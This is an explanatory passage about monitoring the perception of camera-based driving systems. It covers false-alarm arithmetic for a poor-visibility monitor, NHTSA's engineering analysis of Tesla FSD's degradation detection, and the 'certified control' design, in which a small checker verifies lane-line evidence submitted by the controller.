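An early threshold causes more unnecessary alarms. At 0.48, the alarm sounds in every moderate fog, including fogs that never approach the limit of the proof.

The monitor also makes errors. Suppose it makes one decision per second, the image is outside the range covered by the certificate in one second out of 10,000, and the monitor detects 99% of those cases but raises a false alarm in 0.1% of normal seconds. The driver then gets about 3.6 false alarms per hour, and only about 9% of all alarms are genuine. Drivers would probably learn to ignore the alarms. Requiring three positive decisions in a row would remove many false alarms but delay every genuine warning by two seconds.

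Missed alarms are harder to count because they leave no record in the monitor's log. Someone has to label recorded drives without looking at the monitor's output, then check whether the monitor reacted in time. By the formula for clean runs, 299 independent drives in poor visibility without a missed alarm would show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 1%. Including drives in good visibility would make the miss rate look lower without testing whether the monitor reacts to poor visibility.

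### The US investigation of Tesla

An investigation by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) concerns a monitor of this kind in cars on the road. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, observes the road only with cameras, and the driver has to supervise it. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it introduced a "degradation detection system" to recognise poor visibility and warn the driver.

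NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four reported crashes, and upgraded it to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026), the document that opened the engineering analysis, estimates that 3,203,754 vehicles are affected. It lists nine incidents, all crashes and one fatal, and names six more recent incidents for analysis.

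In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras' view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. NHTSA has concerns about both the original system and the updated one, but still calls the problem an alleged defect.

Tesla began developing the update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. NHTSA reports that, by Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine incidents if the cars had had it. It would not necessarily have prevented those three, and by the same analysis it would have made no difference in the other six. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying crashes consistently, so the true number of crashes may be higher.

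Tesla has said publicly that a technique it calls "direct photon-counting" eliminates the loss of performance in glare. Outsiders can't readily judge the evidence because Tesla asked NHTSA to withhold marked parts of the company's first response (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2024).

In July 2026 NHTSA asked for much of the information an engineer would need to judge a monitor. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility after it comes into view, how soon an alert follows, and how much time passes between the alert and disengagement. It also asks for counts of false and missed detections, and any trade-offs Tesla observed after reducing false alarms. The request also covers a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Such a change makes unnecessary alarms less annoying but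 could make genuine ones easier to miss.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including those about the crashes and reducing false alarms. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), written after a crash on 13 October, describes the investigation as active.

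The investigation covered crashes in glare, fog and airborne dust. In many of them, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A certified limit on steering error in fog wouldn't have made FSD brake for a vehicle it wasn't detecting. NHTSA's documents also contain no measurements of steering error or room in the lane. The case therefore provides evidence about how hard it is to detect degraded images and warn in time, but little about lane-keeping margins.

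### Certified control

Jackson and colleagues propose a different use of certificates, called certified control. While the car is driving, the main controller must submit evidence for each proposed action, and a small independent checker blocks the action if the evidence is inadequate. This evidence is the "certificate". It applies to one action at one moment and doesn't require a perturbation range fixed in advance.

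A monitor should be simple enough to verify, intervene only when necessary, and catch the real dangers. These requirements conflict, because a monitor that interprets the camera image itself needs complex software to meet the last two, and then nobody can verify it. The researchers therefore leave the difficult interpretation to the controller and have the monitor check the result, since checking an answer is usually easier than finding one.

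For lane lines, the controller submits the camera image, a curve for each line, and the settings needed to process the image. The checker then does two tests:

1. It checks that the lines are parallel and the right distance apart, which is 12 feet on a US freeway.
2. It picks out edges and bright areas in the image and checks that the proposed lines match them closely enough.

The researchers ran this checker on recorded drives with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, including a rainy night. It caught several lane-detection errors, all of which openpilot corrected by itself within a few seconds. The researchers had not formally verified this lane-line checker, but they did verify one for obstacles, which checks laser-scanner readings. It has 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 in the controller it supervises.

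The lane-line checker could also monitor image quality. If darkness or blur makes the lines too faint, no proposed curve will match the image well enough, and the checker will reject the evidence. But it does so only after the lines have disappeared, so it gives no advance warning. The checker also checks each frame separately, so another vehicle that briefly hides a line can cause a rejection. And if a fault in the controller produces poor evidence for a safe action, the checker blocks that action too, which is dangerous when the intervention that follows is itself risky, such as sudden braking on a motorway.

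The approach suits modular designs, because an end-to-end network doesn't output lane-line positions that can be used as evidence. An engineer could add a separate lane detector, but the checker would then also have to test whether the network's steering command fits the detected lane.
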